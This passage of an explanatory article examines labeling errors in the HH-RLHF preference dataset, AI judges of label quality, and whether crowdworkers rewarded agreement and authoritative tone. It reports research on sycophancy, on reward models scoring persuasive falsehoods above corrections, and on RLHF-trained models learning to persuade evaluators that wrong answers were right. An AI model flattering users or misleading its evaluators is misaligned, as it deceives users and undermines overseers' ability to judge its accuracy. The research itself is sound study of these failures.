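The 39 percent is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of Anthropic's reward model, which predicted about 72 percent of workers' choices. The model couldn't have predicted random slips, so they can account for at most about 28 percent of the labels. The remaining 11 points or more would have to be errors that the reward model also made. Cleanlab is poorly suited to finding such errors because its classifier learns from the same labels. The classifier was probably just weaker than Anthropic's model and flagged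 many labels because it couldn't predict them.

The check of 50 replies is the only one in the table that tested factual accuracy. With so few replies, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A reply can be factually wrong and still be the better of the two, so the result doesn't mean that 40 percent of the labels were wrong. The result fits Anthropic's finding that workers often chose replies with dead links. An agreement rate wouldn't have shown this if most workers skipped the same fact-checking.

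### Can an AI model judge the labels?

The 15 percent is probably the closest to a count of clear mistakes, because Song and colleagues instructed Gemini to flag a label only if it was objectively wrong, not if the choice was a toss-up. To search for bad labels, they also found the 15 pairs with the most similar conversations to each training pair and gave them one at a time to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to measure how much each changed the model's confidence in the worker's choice. Gemini flagged the label as wrong on 32 percent of the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual shifts, about twice the rate for random pairs.

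The errors include fake web addresses, replies that break off mid-sentence, and needless clarifying questions chosen over direct answers. In one test pair, a user who has had a few drinks thinks they are fine to drive. The label favors a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that suggests a bus or an Uber. That label is clearly wrong, but it may not reflect anyone's preference. Anthropic's red-teaming workers had to pick the more harmful reply, so a worker who forgot this would produce a reversed label.

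Other labels may have been flagged because Gemini and the workers had different instructions. Gemini's instructions put harmlessness above helpfulness, while Anthropic's helpfulness workers had to pick the more helpful and honest reply. A worker could therefore have followed the instructions correctly and still had a label flagged as wrong.

AI judges don't agree with each other much either. Song and colleagues had Gemini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same 448 suspicious pairs from the test set. Any two of them agreed on 60 to 68 percent of pairs, and all three agreed on 48 percent, which implies an average of about 65 percent for two judges. Because they rejected 38, 35 and 25 percent of the pairs respectively, chance alone would give about 56 percent. The chance-corrected score is

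(0.65 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.2

which is slightly below the 0.26 between Anthropic's workers and its researchers. Suspicious pairs are harder than ordinary ones, so the judges would probably do better on a random sample. But the result shows that replacing people with strong models doesn't remove the problem of deciding what counts as an error.

The researchers also had three models, Qwen3.5-9B (after training on this data), Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma3-12B, choose between the replies in the whole test set. The models picked the labeled choice 61 to 65 percent of the time, close to the 63 percent for Anthropic's researchers in 2022. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it fits the view that the 63 percent wasn't mainly due to carelessness by Anthropic's researchers.

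An AI judge is probably more trustworthy where a comparison has a right answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used data other than HH-RLHF, researchers had a language model, guided by human labels, relabel comparisons that people had already verified. It matched people on 87 percent of the objective comparisons and 77 percent of the subjective ones. The gap suggests that some of what is counted as noise in an AI audit of HH-RLHF reflects differences in taste.

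### Did workers reward agreement and confidence?

A reward model can also learn to favour sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the worker's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

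Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply workers chose, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor than matching the user's beliefs. The researchers wrote in their definition that authoritative replies "may not adequately express nuance", so a preference for them could reduce accuracy, but they didn't test whether these replies contained more errors.

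A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), makes the preference for agreement look less harmful. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade 18,060 HH-RLHF examples in which the user makes a claim. The model judged whether the claim was valid, then how far each reply agreed with it. It had matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 test items.

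The preferred reply was more agreeable than the other one in 35.5 percent of cases, less agreeable in 24.9 percent and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap varied with the user's claim:

- **Valid factual claims:** 14.5 points.
- **Contested moral or interpersonal claims:** 14.7 points.
- **Invalid moral or interpersonal claims:** 3.4 points.

It also fell from 12.5 points when the stakes were low to 2.9 when they were high. Workers mostly rewarded agreement where it was deserved or at least defensible. The researchers add that a model might still learn the cruder lesson that agreeing with users is rewarded. An agreement rate doesn't show whether workers rewarded deserved agreement or flattery.

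Sharma and colleagues also directly tested whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and showed five crowdworkers two replies to each. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. The workers couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

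These weren't the workers who labeled HH-RLHF, and the false replies were unusually convincing. The researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary replies would fool people less often. Still, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF, also scored the false reply above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95 percent of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false reply above a full explanation 45 percent of the time.

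### Were the labels good enough anyway?

The main reply to these findings is that RLHF worked. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and Anthropic's models did better on TruthfulQA after training. A reward model learns from so many comparisons that it can still work when many of them are wrong.

For random slips this is correct. Suppose 90 percent of careful labelers would pick reply A, and slips reverse a quarter of all labels. The share of labels for A is then

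0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

The reward model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. If slips reverse a share e of the labels, a company needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn the same thing, which is four times as many when e is a quarter.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers randomly reversed a growing share of the labels in HH-RLHF and three other datasets. Reward models still performed fairly well on all four. The predictions of the HH-RLHF models drifted towards 50 percent sooner than most, and the researchers take this as a possible sign that the labels were noisier to begin with. HH-RLHF contains more pairs of similar replies than at least one of the other datasets, which could also cause the drift.

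Song and colleagues trained a language model directly on the uncorrected comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that it disagreed with many of the bad labels. It matched the worker's choice on 71 percent of ordinary training pairs but only 41 percent of pairs whose labels Gemini called wrong. On 142 test pairs with reversed labels, it picked the reply Gemini preferred 69 percent of the time, about as often as it got ordinary pairs right. If most workers had shared these errors, the model should have learned them and done worse than guessing on the reversed pairs.

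Correcting the flagged training labels raised accuracy on the corrected test set only from 69.2 to 69.8 percent. When the last part of training was repeated with five random seeds, the gain was 0.15 points. But the correction changed only about 2.4 percent of the training data, which is about a sixth of the wrong labels if 15 percent are wrong. The search flagged labels that clashed with similar comparisons, so it probably missed errors that similar comparisons share.

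Accuracy on pairs may also understate the benefit of cleaner data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on the more robust HH-RLHF pairs and another on the full set. The language model trained against the first reward model did better, even though that reward model was trained on fewer labels.

The averaging argument also assumes that labelers' mistakes fall evenly on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues studied two other RLHF datasets, in which people rated how harmful something was, and found that inconsistent labelers leaned in one direction. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ratings may be more prone to this bias than comparisons, because a person who rates everything high can still choose fairly between two replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also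 shift many labelers' judgments in the same direction during a session.

The evidence that RLHF worked also comes mostly from human approval, which is what the method trains for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares approval with correctness on question answering and programming, where answers can be checked. With an imperfect reward, models learned to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this reward did not depend on how well models explained their answers, and evaluators often marked answers "unsure" after reading unconvincing explanations.

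These were different evaluators, judging harder tasks than most in the four papers, so the effect may not be the same size in those papers. But when evaluators can't check the answers themselves, a rise in their approval is weak evidence that a model has become more accurate.
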